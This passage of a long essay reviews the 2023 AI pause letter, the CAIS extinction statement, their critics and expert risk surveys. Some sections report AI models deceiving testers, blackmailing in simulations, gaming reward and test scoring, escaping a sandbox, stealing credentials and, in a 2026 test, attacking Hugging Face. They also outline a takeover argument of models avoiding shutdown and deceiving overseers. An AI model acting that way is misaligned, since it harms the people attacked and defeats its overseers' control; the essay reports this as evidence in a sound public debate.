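The first of the 12 works in the letter's opening footnote was a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, on the harms of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. All four criticised the letter within days. Mitchell told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that FLI was treating "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and setting priorities that suited its supporters. Bender called some of the letter's claims "unhinged".

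Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut objected too. She had co-written a paper arguing that AI already in use could worsen existential risks, for instance by influencing decisions about nuclear war or climate change. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she said.

Max Tegmark, FLI's president, replied that citing people meant claiming only that they endorsed that particular sentence, not the whole letter. That is a fair rule, but the sentence was about systems with human-competitive intelligence. As Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* points out, none of the concerns in "Stochastic Parrots" was about AI becoming too powerful, and Dori-Hacohen's point was that the danger didn't require human-level AI. FLI had therefore used their work to support a claim they hadn't made. Dan Hendrycks, the director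 of the Center for AI Safety, was also cited in the footnote, but he stood by the letter.

### Why the experts signed

Press coverage treated the signatories as a group with a single view. Months later, Fortune (2023) still reported that they had cited the possibility that AI was on a path to a superintelligence that could threaten civilisation. In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) checked this by asking signatories about their views.

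Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec wrote their study, which was not peer-reviewed, for a spring 2023 course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses they could find, plus nearly all the early ones from MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions (about 26 per cent). They interviewed 21 of these signatories, and the rest filled in online forms. The participants came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads.

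Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, didn't think anyone who signed had really expected one. A large majority also did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter suggest. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi, whose name FLI displayed prominently, said he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

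They signed anyway because they thought AI development was moving too fast, and a famous letter was a good way to say so in public. Some hoped to reach the developers. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". Others, including Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, were thinking of governments. Winfield said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Still others mainly wanted the public to pay attention.

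They mostly feared things that were already happening or looked close, such as misinformation, lost jobs, weapons, and the power of a few companies. Several of their worries were about what it means to deal with a human being. Camilo Rojas, who studies wearable technology, objected to chatbots that speak "as if it was a human", especially ones that developers sell as personal coaches. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, expected criminals to clone people's voices for fake kidnapping calls. John Edwards, an emeritus professor in Britain, feared that people would end up believing only what they heard face to face.

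A few did fear extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, opposed building anything beyond GPT-4 and said that even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity was too high.

The sample is small and over-represents people from MIT. Signatories with reservations may have been more likely to answer a student's email. Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May, after weeks of public criticism, when signatories might have wanted to distance themselves from the more dramatic passages. So we can't infer from the study what share of the 30,000 signatories held each view, but it does show that the list was not a poll of experts on human extinction. FLI had acknowledged on 31 March that not all the signatories fully agreed with the letter, though it didn't say what they disagreed about.

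### The harms already happening

On 31 March the four "Stochastic Parrots" authors published a joint reply through DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru had founded. They accused FLI of "fearmongering and AI hype", and said it had ignored how AI companies were already exploiting workers, taking data on a massive scale, spreading synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They blamed longtermism, the view that protecting the very long-run future is among our most important moral duties, and argued that it distracts people from those who are suffering now.

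The four researchers also objected to the letter's vocabulary. They argued that writing about "digital minds" encourages people to imagine a sentient being behind a chatbot's words, so that users trust the output too much and responsibility seems to pass from the company to the machine. This criticism also concerns human identity. In its third question, FLI worried that machines might replace people, while the researchers thought that talking this way about machines already blurred the difference between the two.

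Their own proposals were more modest but more concrete than a moratorium. They wanted laws requiring companies to make clear when media is synthetic, to disclose their training data and the design of their models, and to answer for what their products generate. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as migrants, artists and the workers who filter violent material out of chatbots. They agreed with FLI about watermarks and that unelected tech leaders shouldn't make decisions about AI, but added that academics who depended on Silicon Valley's money shouldn't make them either.

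FLI answered that it took present harms seriously, that it had supported laws against them, including the European Union's AI Act, and that concern for one kind of harm doesn't exclude concern for the other. That is true of FLI's work as a whole. The critics also went too far when they claimed that the letter addressed none of these problems, since two of its four questions are about propaganda and jobs, and its policies include liability and audits. But the letter doesn't mention bias, data theft or working conditions, and a pause on training new models would have done nothing about models already on sale.

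Signatories and critics seem to have been closer in their views than in what they wrote. Winfield, who signed the letter, was angry about the treatment of content moderators in Kenya, which was one of the critics' main examples.

### Whether the letter misread the dangers

Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with FLI that misinformation, work and safety were three of the main areas of risk, but they complained that FLI had picked the speculative version of each.

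On misinformation, FLI feared a flood of machine-made propaganda. The critics replied that writing disinformation was already easy and that the hard part was getting people to see it. They were more worried about ordinary users trusting a chatbot that produces plausible sentences whether or not they are true. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41. On jobs, the critics argued that GPT-4's high marks in professional exams revealed little about its usefulness at work, and they expected AI to shift power from workers to companies rather than make all workers obsolete. On safety, they pointed to weaknesses that did not depend on superintelligence. Users had already tricked nearly every chatbot into leaking confidential details, and hackers might do much worse once companies connected chatbots to people's email or bank accounts.

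They also thought that a pause treated AI too much like nuclear weapons. Language models were far cheaper to build, and knowledge of how to build them was widespread. A compressed model of roughly GPT-3's class could already run on a 2020 laptop. They preferred to regulate AI applications one by one, under rules like those for product safety. They warned that exaggerating what the models could do would help the companies by advertising their products and giving them an excuse for secrecy.

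FLI's narrow demand partly answers the point about containment, because a limit on the very largest training runs would have affected only a handful of firms. But if small developers can match the big ones a year or two later, such a limit would only cause a delay.

The underlying disagreement is about how far AI capabilities will go, and how soon. Narayanan was judging the chatbots of spring 2023, though Techdirt quotes him as calling FLI's last two questions "valid long-term concerns" that people had repeatedly used to divert attention from present harms. His priorities look right if systems that can escape human control are decades away, but if they are a few years away, regulating one application at a time leaves out the main danger. FLI admitted that it might be wrong about the timing, but argued that the consequences of being right were serious enough to act on.

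### Whether a pause would help rivals

Some critics suspected a commercial motive. The blog post *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* argues that a limit set at GPT-4's level was in effect aimed at OpenAI, because rivals could use the six months to improve their own models. Some of those rivals employed signatories. Musk's ties to OpenAI and FLI added to the suspicion. He had co-founded OpenAI and left on bad terms in 2018, and his foundation had given FLI about $4.2 million in 2021, which PC Gamer describes as the largest listed donation that year.

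Tegmark told Reuters that he found the idea "quite hilarious" and that Musk had no role in drafting the letter. FLI responded to the related fear that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that, and that nobody "wins" by building a system they can't control.

Tegmark's denial is credible as far as FLI's motives go, but the critics were right that the rule would have stopped the leader from advancing while everyone behind it continued. FLI replied that six months is too short for a competitor to catch up, but then it is probably also too short to invent safety protocols, agree on them and build the institutions to enforce them. A pause long enough for that work would give rivals much more time to catch up.

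### The objection that six months was too little

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had signed the mild letter of 2015, refused to sign this one. He wrote in Time magazine on 29 March, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), that a six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respected those who had signed. But he thought that FLI was understating the danger and "asking for too little to solve it". He was concerned with what would happen after AI overtook human intelligence. He expected the first such system to kill everyone, leaving no chance of a second attempt, unless researchers had already solved the safety problem, which he thought could easily take thirty years.

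He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the big computing clusters, track the sale of specialised chips and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as methods became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

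Yudkowsky's proposal at least answers several questions that FLI left open, since it includes a measure, a means of checking and a penalty. Whether the penalty makes sense depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's near-certainty can accept a greater risk of nuclear war to avoid the catastrophe. At a probability of 5 or 10 per cent the penalty looks reckless, particularly as bombing another country's data centre could start the war without stopping the research. FLI couldn't get a few companies to agree to its proposal, and Yudkowsky's needed far more international agreement.

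### What happened to the demand

No lab paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. A year later, FLI noted that the companies had instead invested vast sums in infrastructure to train even larger systems. The Decoder judged in 2025 that the letter had made headlines and started a debate but had not affected the industry's pace. Companies did suspend some of their training in 2026, after incidents involving their own systems.

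Reiner thought in April 2023 that the labs had probably slowed down a little, though he admitted it was impossible to know how fast they would otherwise have gone. There is no good evidence either way. Most of the interviewed signatories had hoped for attention from the public and from governments, and the letter was much more successful at getting that than at getting a pause.

The critics' best example was Musk, who by July 2023 had launched his own AI company, xAI. He said it would try to "understand the universe" and prevent the extinction of mankind. This doesn't prove that he signed in bad faith, and it is little evidence about the thousands of signatories with no company to promote. But the letter did not bind its signatories, including those with the money to build the systems it warned about. When FLI published a statement on superintelligence in 2025, Futurism noted that Musk's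 name was missing.

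## May 2023: the one-sentence statement on extinction

On 30 May 2023, two months after the call for a six-month pause, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) released a one-sentence statement signed by more than 350 people. They agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", together with other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton (who had left Google that month), Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. CAIS first called the text the *Statement on AI Risk* but later renamed it the *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. The new title fits better because extinction is the only danger from AI mentioned in it.

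### What the signatories agreed to

Anyone who signs the statement accepts one factual claim, that AI could cause human extinction and that the chance is large enough to worry about. They don't commit to a probability, a date or a cause. A biologist who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus can sign, and so can a computer scientist who fears that machines will escape human control. But extinction is narrower than existential risk, so someone who expects AI to prop up a permanent dictatorship without killing everyone doesn't necessarily have a reason to sign.

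"Mitigating" a risk means reducing it, and a small reduction counts. The head of an AI company can therefore sign the statement and keep building AI if he thinks his company's safety work makes disaster less likely. Someone who believes only a ban would help can sign too.

"A global priority" is a little firmer, since it is hard to reconcile with leaving the matter to one company or country. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that the world had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI needed "the same level of effort". But the signatories don't call reducing the risk from AI the highest priority, and they don't say who should act or what should give way to it.

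The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war is the most ambiguous part of the statement. It could mean that AI is as likely to cause a disaster, that the disaster would be as bad, or only that AI deserves similar attention. Strictly, the signatories endorsed only the last. CAIS went further by comparing the dangers themselves in the headline of its press release, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War".

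The two examples also suggest different policies. Governments prepare for pandemics mainly by watching for outbreaks and funding research. To limit nuclear weapons, they also control materials and inspect each other's facilities. A signatory thinking of pandemics might want more safety research, while one thinking of nuclear weapons might want inspectors in data centres.

### Why the heads of AI companies signed

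Hendrycks left out specific measures on purpose. He told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that CAIS hadn't wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because such a list "dilutes the message". He hoped to unite experts who shared a general concern but disagreed about the specific risks or remedies.

CAIS first showed the sentence to a few prominent researchers, including Hinton. The sentence then reached the major AI companies, where some employees signed it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed, though none of them had signed the pause letter.

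The most obvious explanation is that the statement, unlike the pause letter, did not commit them to doing anything. It also matched what they were already telling governments. All three had met President Biden that month to discuss regulation, and Altman had told a Senate committee that the risks justified government intervention. A week before the statement, he and two colleagues had proposed an international AI safety body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

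Hendrycks described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such fears only in private. He said that even people in the field wrongly believed there were just "a handful of doomers". The list of signatories made that belief harder to hold, since it included professors at Chinese universities, specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology, and a former president of Estonia. CAIS confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. No leader of Meta signed, nor did its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun.

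### The argument behind the sentence

The signatories gave no reasons for thinking that AI might kill everyone. Some of them did so elsewhere. In June 2023 Hendrycks and two colleagues published *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which sorts the dangers into malicious use, competitive races, accidents in careless organisations, and "rogue" AI systems that people cannot control. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues concentrated on the last of these in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024. Put together, their argument goes roughly like this:

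1. Companies will build AI that outperforms people at most intellectual work, including planning, persuasion and programming.
2. AI will do more and more of the work of building AI, so progress may accelerate.
3. Developers can't reliably give such a system the goals they intend, or check which goals it has learned.
4. A system with the wrong goals has a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, as the 2015 research agenda argued, and to deceive people who might stop it.
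5. Companies and governments are competing, so they will hand important tasks to such systems before anyone has solved the problem.
6. People find that they cannot take back control, and what the system does next kills them all, either deliberately or as a side effect.

Malicious use is a more direct route to extinction, since a person supplies the harmful goal. Bova (2023) reports in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity* that Hendrycks included bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics among the possible dangers he listed for journalists in May 2023.

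The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports some of these claims much better than others.

### Machines that outperform people

AI has improved a great deal since the signatories made this prediction. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that by September 2026, AI systems were answering mathematical questions that had been open for decades and had helped scientists design new viruses. Companies were using AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to contact suppliers and negotiate contracts, although the agents still made mistakes.

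The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that this trend leads to superintelligence. He argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity that rises from animals to humans to machines, that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that later models will be more intelligent still and eventually surpass humans.

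The extinction argument requires only a machine that is better than people at enough of the things that matter in a conflict. Pinker is right that a machine could not work out all of biology by thinking very hard, but the machine wouldn't have to be all-knowing. Alexander doesn't say in his reply when such a machine might exist, and researchers disagree. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 of them. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than half thought AI needed a technical breakthrough to match humans across a wide range of intellectual tasks, and that 69.6 per cent thought superintelligence required one.

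### AI that builds better AI

Researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI systems doing the research to build more capable ones, with less and less human work. If each generation built the next faster, people might have very little time to notice and correct a problem.

Some systems can already do a little of this. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, proposes and tests changes to itself, including changes that make it better at finding further changes. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) argues that such results don't by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. That seems right, because a program can get better at improving its own code and then run out of easy improvements.

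OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that his company's internal results had made him more confident that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. Outsiders can't easily check those results. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, who disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion is possible, how soon it might come and how dangerous it would be.

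The case for extinction risk doesn't depend on a sudden intelligence explosion, because slow progress could also end with machines that people can't control. But slow progress would give governments and researchers many more chances to respond, so someone who rejects an explosion should probably lower their estimate of the risk.

### Goals that nobody chose

The most direct evidence comes from researchers' experiments. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* describes stress tests in which Anthropic's models behaved deceptively, and simulations in which models resorted to blackmail. In another experiment, researchers trained a model that could exploit flaws in how they rewarded it. In later hacking tests, the model broke out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it, then stole credentials and attacked infrastructure to complete its task.

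Researchers designed these tests to provoke bad behaviour, so the results don't show how often it would happen in ordinary use. Simulated break-outs also don't prove that a model could escape from a real company. But in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, during a test. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them and to outwit it. Nobody had asked them to attack the company; they did so because it helped with the task, much as the signatories' argument predicts.

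This is good evidence that developers can't yet reliably control what their systems try to do, but much weaker evidence that a future system would seek power over people, since the agents had a very limited goal. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research (work on making AI act as people intend) at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the risk from available models was low. He was worried about superintelligence, and said researchers had no solution for it yet and were not clearly on track to find one.

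### Handing over control

David Krueger, who runs Evitable, a non-profit working on large-scale AI risks, told the Los Angeles Times that people increasingly delegate decisions to AI, even whom to kill in a war. If they keep doing so, an AI system wouldn't have to seize power, because people would already have given it much of that power.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who had criticised the pause letter, argue by contrast in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people and organisations will keep most of the control, and that supervising AI will become a growing part of human work. They expect AI's economic and social effects to take decades, as electricity's did. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told Mounk that many bottlenecks lie between a more capable model and its effects on the world, good or bad.

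Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is convincing about the economy. Before a hospital can use an AI system safely, it must spend years testing the system, training staff and settling who is liable for mistakes. But the same bottlenecks protect us less well from harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't have to wait for anyone to adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor write that they are describing what they see as the median outcome. A signatory who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent agrees with them that the median outcome is survival, but is worried about the other cases.

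### From disaster to extinction

The last part of the argument has the least evidence. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Hinton, who gave some possible mechanisms in September 2026. He thought a superintelligent system could cause chaos just by talking to people, design "very nasty" viruses or launch devastating cyberattacks, and that there were "countless other ways it could get rid of us if it wanted to".

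Any of these could kill a very large number of people, but killing everyone is much harder. Some people live on remote islands, and others would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening. The best reply is that a far more intelligent opponent would deal with the survivors in ways we haven't thought of. That may be true, but nobody can test it, and how likely it seems to someone depends mostly on how powerful they already expect the system to be.

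Expert warnings of AI catastrophe are often about something much smaller than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. They put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10 per cent for 18 of the risks if companies and governments carried on as usual, and for five even with practical precautions. But an outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths (about one in 8,000 people worldwide) or more than $100 billion in losses, even if nobody died.

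### How much depends on the probability

People who take extinction risk seriously often multiply the probability of a disaster by the number of people it would kill. The result is the expected number of deaths. With a world population of about 8 billion, it comes out like this:

| Assumed chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million |
| 5% | 400 million |
| 1% | 80 million |
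| 0.1% | 8 million |
| 0.01% | 800,000 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 8,000 |

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance, over the same period, of a pandemic that kills 10 million people. The expected death toll is 5 million. Extinction from AI is the larger problem on this measure if its probability is above 0.0625 per cent, or one in 1,600. A researcher who puts the chance at one in a thousand could therefore sign the CAIS sentence and, without contradiction, think AI will almost certainly not kill everyone. A researcher who puts it at one in a million should rank extinction from AI far below the pandemic.

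The same difference affects how much a safety programme is worth. A programme that removes one hundredth of the risk prevents 8 million expected deaths if the risk is 10 per cent, but only 8,000 if it is 0.01 per cent. Sensible people who value lives equally may arrive at either estimate. Counting the future generations who would never be born makes every figure larger, but it doesn't help anyone choose the probability.

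### What AI researchers estimate

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys asking researchers who publish at leading AI conferences about the future of AI. These surveys are the best-known attempt to find out what AI researchers believe.

| Year of survey | Respondents | Bad outcome in the question | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Long-run effects that are "extremely bad", such as human extinction | 5% |
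| 2022 | 738 | The same | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe loss of power | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | The same | 10% |

The numbers of respondents come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the report on the latest round. AI Impacts collected the answers for that round in December 2024 but didn't publish them until September 2026, so they predate most of the evidence above.

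*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the 2016 survey, shows that the researchers were more hopeful than the headline figure suggests. Their median estimate of the chance of an "extremely good" outcome was 20 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for an extremely bad one. The argument for an intelligence explosion was thought likely to be broadly correct by 29 per cent of the researchers and unlikely by half.

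*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) records that in 2023 the researchers estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The wording includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs, so it is broader than the risk of extinction in the CAIS sentence. If a researcher's estimate is 10 per cent and half of that is for disempowerment, the probability of extinction is only 5 per cent, and multiplying 10 per cent by 8 billion would overstate the expected deaths.

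The answers also varied widely, which the median doesn't show. In 2023 the median was 5 per cent, but the mean was 16.2 per cent because some people gave very high estimates. For the 2024 survey, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3 per cent. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. The median doubled between the two surveys, although the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion could have moved the median from 5 to 10 per cent.

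Grace and her colleagues also found that, depending on how the question was worded, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. According to Vox's *Thousands of AI experts are torn about what they’ve created*, many of those who thought very bad outcomes likely also thought very good ones likely, so the field doesn't divide neatly into optimists and pessimists.

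The low response rate is the main reason to doubt the results. In the latest survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 researchers and received 2,052 answers, about 10 per cent. It then removed people it had invited by mistake. In 2016 about a fifth replied. Researchers who worry about extinction may be more willing to fill in a long survey about the future of AI, and the organisers are worried about it themselves. On the other hand, AI Impacts thinks the survey under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it samples from.

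In an extreme case of self-selection, the organisers of a public event on existential risk at Harvard asked their audience a nearly identical question before it began. The mean answer was 50.5 per cent, about three times the researchers' figure. AI Impacts surveys a whole field by email, which is much better than asking people who chose to attend a talk on the subject. But nine in ten did not reply, so the true median for the field could easily be higher or lower than 10 per cent.

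A researcher who gives a high estimate of extinction risk may still worry more about something else. In a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. When AI Impacts asked its respondents about the next thirty years, 83 per cent were substantially or extremely concerned about AI making it easier to spread false information such as deepfakes, compared with 46 per cent for a very powerful AI with badly set goals.

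The respondents also disagreed about the pace of AI development. Asked what global pace would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose faster, 34 per cent slower and 29 per cent the current pace. But 72 per cent wanted more AI safety research. A person could consistently give any of these answers and sign the CAIS statement.

### Whether the estimates mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should disregard such numbers. They first made the case in July 2024 and republished it in September 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. In a new preface, they wrote that the newer estimates were no more rigorous.

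They argue that a probability has no authority of its own. If the two of them announced an 80 per cent chance of aliens landing within ten years, they write, nobody would take it seriously without evidence. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier ones, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. For extinction caused by AI, there are no earlier cases to count and no theory from which to calculate the chance. Knowing how to build AI systems doesn't make a researcher an expert on the chance that one will kill everybody.

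They also argue on political grounds that a government must be able to explain why it restricts what people may do, and that it can't if the forecaster's only explanation is a feeling. They value forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises a long-running panel that forecasts AI progress. They don't accuse forecasters of intending to mislead.

Some signatories partly agree. Hinton said that "nobody knows how to estimate" the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, but in the same interview he called 10 per cent "not an unreasonable estimate". Other well-known estimates refer to different events. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Bengio's 20 per cent for things turning out "catastrophic" and Amodei's 10 to 25 per cent for something going badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Either description could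 include disasters that most people survive.

The 10 per cent figure has become so familiar that chatbots repeat it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The models learned from human text that probably included many of these estimates, so their agreement adds no independent evidence.

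Narayanan and Kapoor are right that none of these numbers comes from a tested method, and that a minister shouldn't treat 10 per cent as a measurement. But not knowing the probability doesn't make it small. A government that does nothing is also relying on a guess, namely that the risk is low enough to ignore. Estimates of expected deaths depend too heavily on the probability to be a sound basis for choosing policies. It is more useful to ask which precautions would be worthwhile across a wide range of probabilities. Safety research and outside testing of new models probably would be, since they are fairly cheap and help with smaller dangers too. A worldwide halt is much harder to justify without a view on whether the risk is nearer to 10 per cent or to one in a million.

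### LeCun and the counter-letter of July 2023

LeCun replied to the CAIS statement on Twitter that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of his list of existential risks, mainly because it didn't exist yet. He thought it was premature to discuss how to make it safe before anyone had a basic design for AI as intelligent as a dog.

This is a reasonable objection to detailed engineering work, since it is hard to design safeguards for a system nobody has planned yet. It is less persuasive about laws and international agreements, which take years to set up. Hendrycks said it wasn't too early to build institutions, and compared the situation with the time before COVID-19, when most of the public gave little thought to pandemics. The comparison with a dog has also held up poorly. AI systems in 2026 may still understand the physical world less well than a dog does, but that didn't prevent them from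 breaking into a company.

On 18 July 2023, more than 1,370 people published a letter to "counter 'A.I. doom'". BCS, the British professional institute for computing, wrote and circulated it. The signatories, most of them based in the UK, included company founders, chief executives and academics. *A.I. experts downplay ‘nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords’* (Taylor, 2023) reports that they said AI was "not an existential threat to humanity" and would change the world for the better if people made the right choices about how to develop and use it.

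The condition at the end is a large concession. If AI will be good provided that people make the right decisions, the results of wrong decisions matter, and the signatories didn't explain why those results couldn't include extinction. Many who signed the CAIS sentence would accept the condition and add only that the wrong decisions could be fatal.

The BCS signatories also had more in common with the other side than their slogan suggests. They wanted strong regulation, international collaboration and a code of conduct. BCS had rejected the pause letter as unrealistic and helpful to bad actors, but it wanted licensed professionals to build and manage AI under internationally recognised standards. As a professional body, BCS would probably benefit from such a system. That is no reason to dismiss its proposal, but the companies were not the only ones with an interest in how governments regulated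 AI.

The counter-letter had nearly four times as many signatures as the CAIS statement had at its launch, which shows that many people in technology rejected the talk of extinction. Neither organiser drew a representative sample, so the counts don't establish whether these people outnumbered those who took the risk seriously.

### Hype and regulatory capture

Other critics questioned the company heads' motives. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, the institute that had criticised the pause letter, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The argument is that people who warn that their product might end the world are also advertising its power. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to a man who shouts "hold me back!" before a fight he doesn't intend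 to have.

Goudarzi (2023) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that AI isn't a natural disaster like a tsunami, and asked why its makers keep releasing and improving it if they are so afraid of it. The usual answer is that a company that stopped alone would fall behind. That is an argument for a joint halt, but in March the same company heads had declined to sign a letter asking for one.

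A more specific charge is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them so that the rules serve the companies instead. Altman had said he favoured requiring the makers of the most advanced models to obtain a government licence. A large company can easily afford the lawyers and testing needed for a licence, but a small rival or a group that gives its models away might not be able to. A public frightened of extinction would be more likely to accept such a system. Rushkoff likewise thought the companies were trying to consolidate their hold on the industry.

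Critics also repeated their complaint from March that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Hendrycks replied that it would be reckless to attend only to present harms and equally reckless to ignore them, and the CAIS press release called it "crucial" to address them. But governments have limited time and staff, and a sentence that mentions only extinction doesn't help people trying to get them to act on bias.

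He said less about the companies' commercial motives. His best evidence was that industry leaders had expressed the same fears in private, where they had nothing to advertise. In 2023, outsiders had to take his word for that. More than three years later, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported his account. Coxon said that executives toned down their fears for the press and that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt".

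The company heads could have been sincerely afraid and still have preferred rules that suited them. Their motives have little bearing on whether the risk is real. Hinton had left Google partly so he could speak freely, and most of the professors on the list had no AI company to promote. The suspicion of regulatory capture is a good reason to examine any licensing scheme a company proposes, but the CAIS statement didn't contain one.

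## 2023 to 2025: what the two letters changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The pause letter reached the press two weeks later, and the one-sentence statement on extinction came out at the end of May. Almost any change in public opinion, the press or government during 2023 could therefore have come from the letters, the products or both.

Some kinds of evidence are still stronger than others. When an official quotes a letter, we know that the letter reached them and seemed useful, though perhaps only as support for a decision already made. A policy that resembles a letter's demands is weaker evidence, because other people were usually asking for the same things. A policy that merely came later shows very little until someone has checked when work on it began. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), for example, write in *Setting the AI Agenda* that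 the European Commission moved swiftly to legislate in response to the debates around the pause letter, but the Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, almost two years before the letter.

### Public opinion before and after

The Pew Research Center has the most useful series, because it has asked large samples of American adults the same question since 2021. In December 2022, 38 per cent said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. By August 2023 it was 52 per cent. Pew surveyed about 11,000 people each time, so the 14-point rise is too large to be sampling error. But those eight months included both letters, the release of GPT-4 and the spread of ChatGPT into schools and offices, and the question was not about extinction.

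Pollsters began asking about the letters' demands only after the letters had appeared, so we don't know how many people supported a pause before then. YouGov found that 58 to 61 per cent of Americans supported a pause, depending on how it phrased the question. On 14 April 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults a more neutrally worded version and estimated support at 51 per cent.

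Rethink Priorities tested the extinction statement on 2 and 3 June, starting three days after its release. It recruited 2,503 American adults through Prolific, an online pool of paid survey-takers, and kept the 2,407 who consented, answered the questions and passed attention checks. It adjusted the results to match the population by age, sex, race, income, education, party and state. Respondents read the statement and rated how far they agreed with it and supported it. An estimated 59 per cent agreed, 26 per cent disagreed and 12 per cent were neutral. An estimated 58 per cent supported it, 22 per cent opposed it and 18 per cent were neutral. People aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree, but a majority of them still supported the statement.

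These figures probably exaggerate support for the statement slightly, because people tend to agree with sentences they are shown in surveys, especially ones that ask nothing of them. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that those who disagreed mostly thought other problems were more pressing, and that 23.4 per cent of them rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction.

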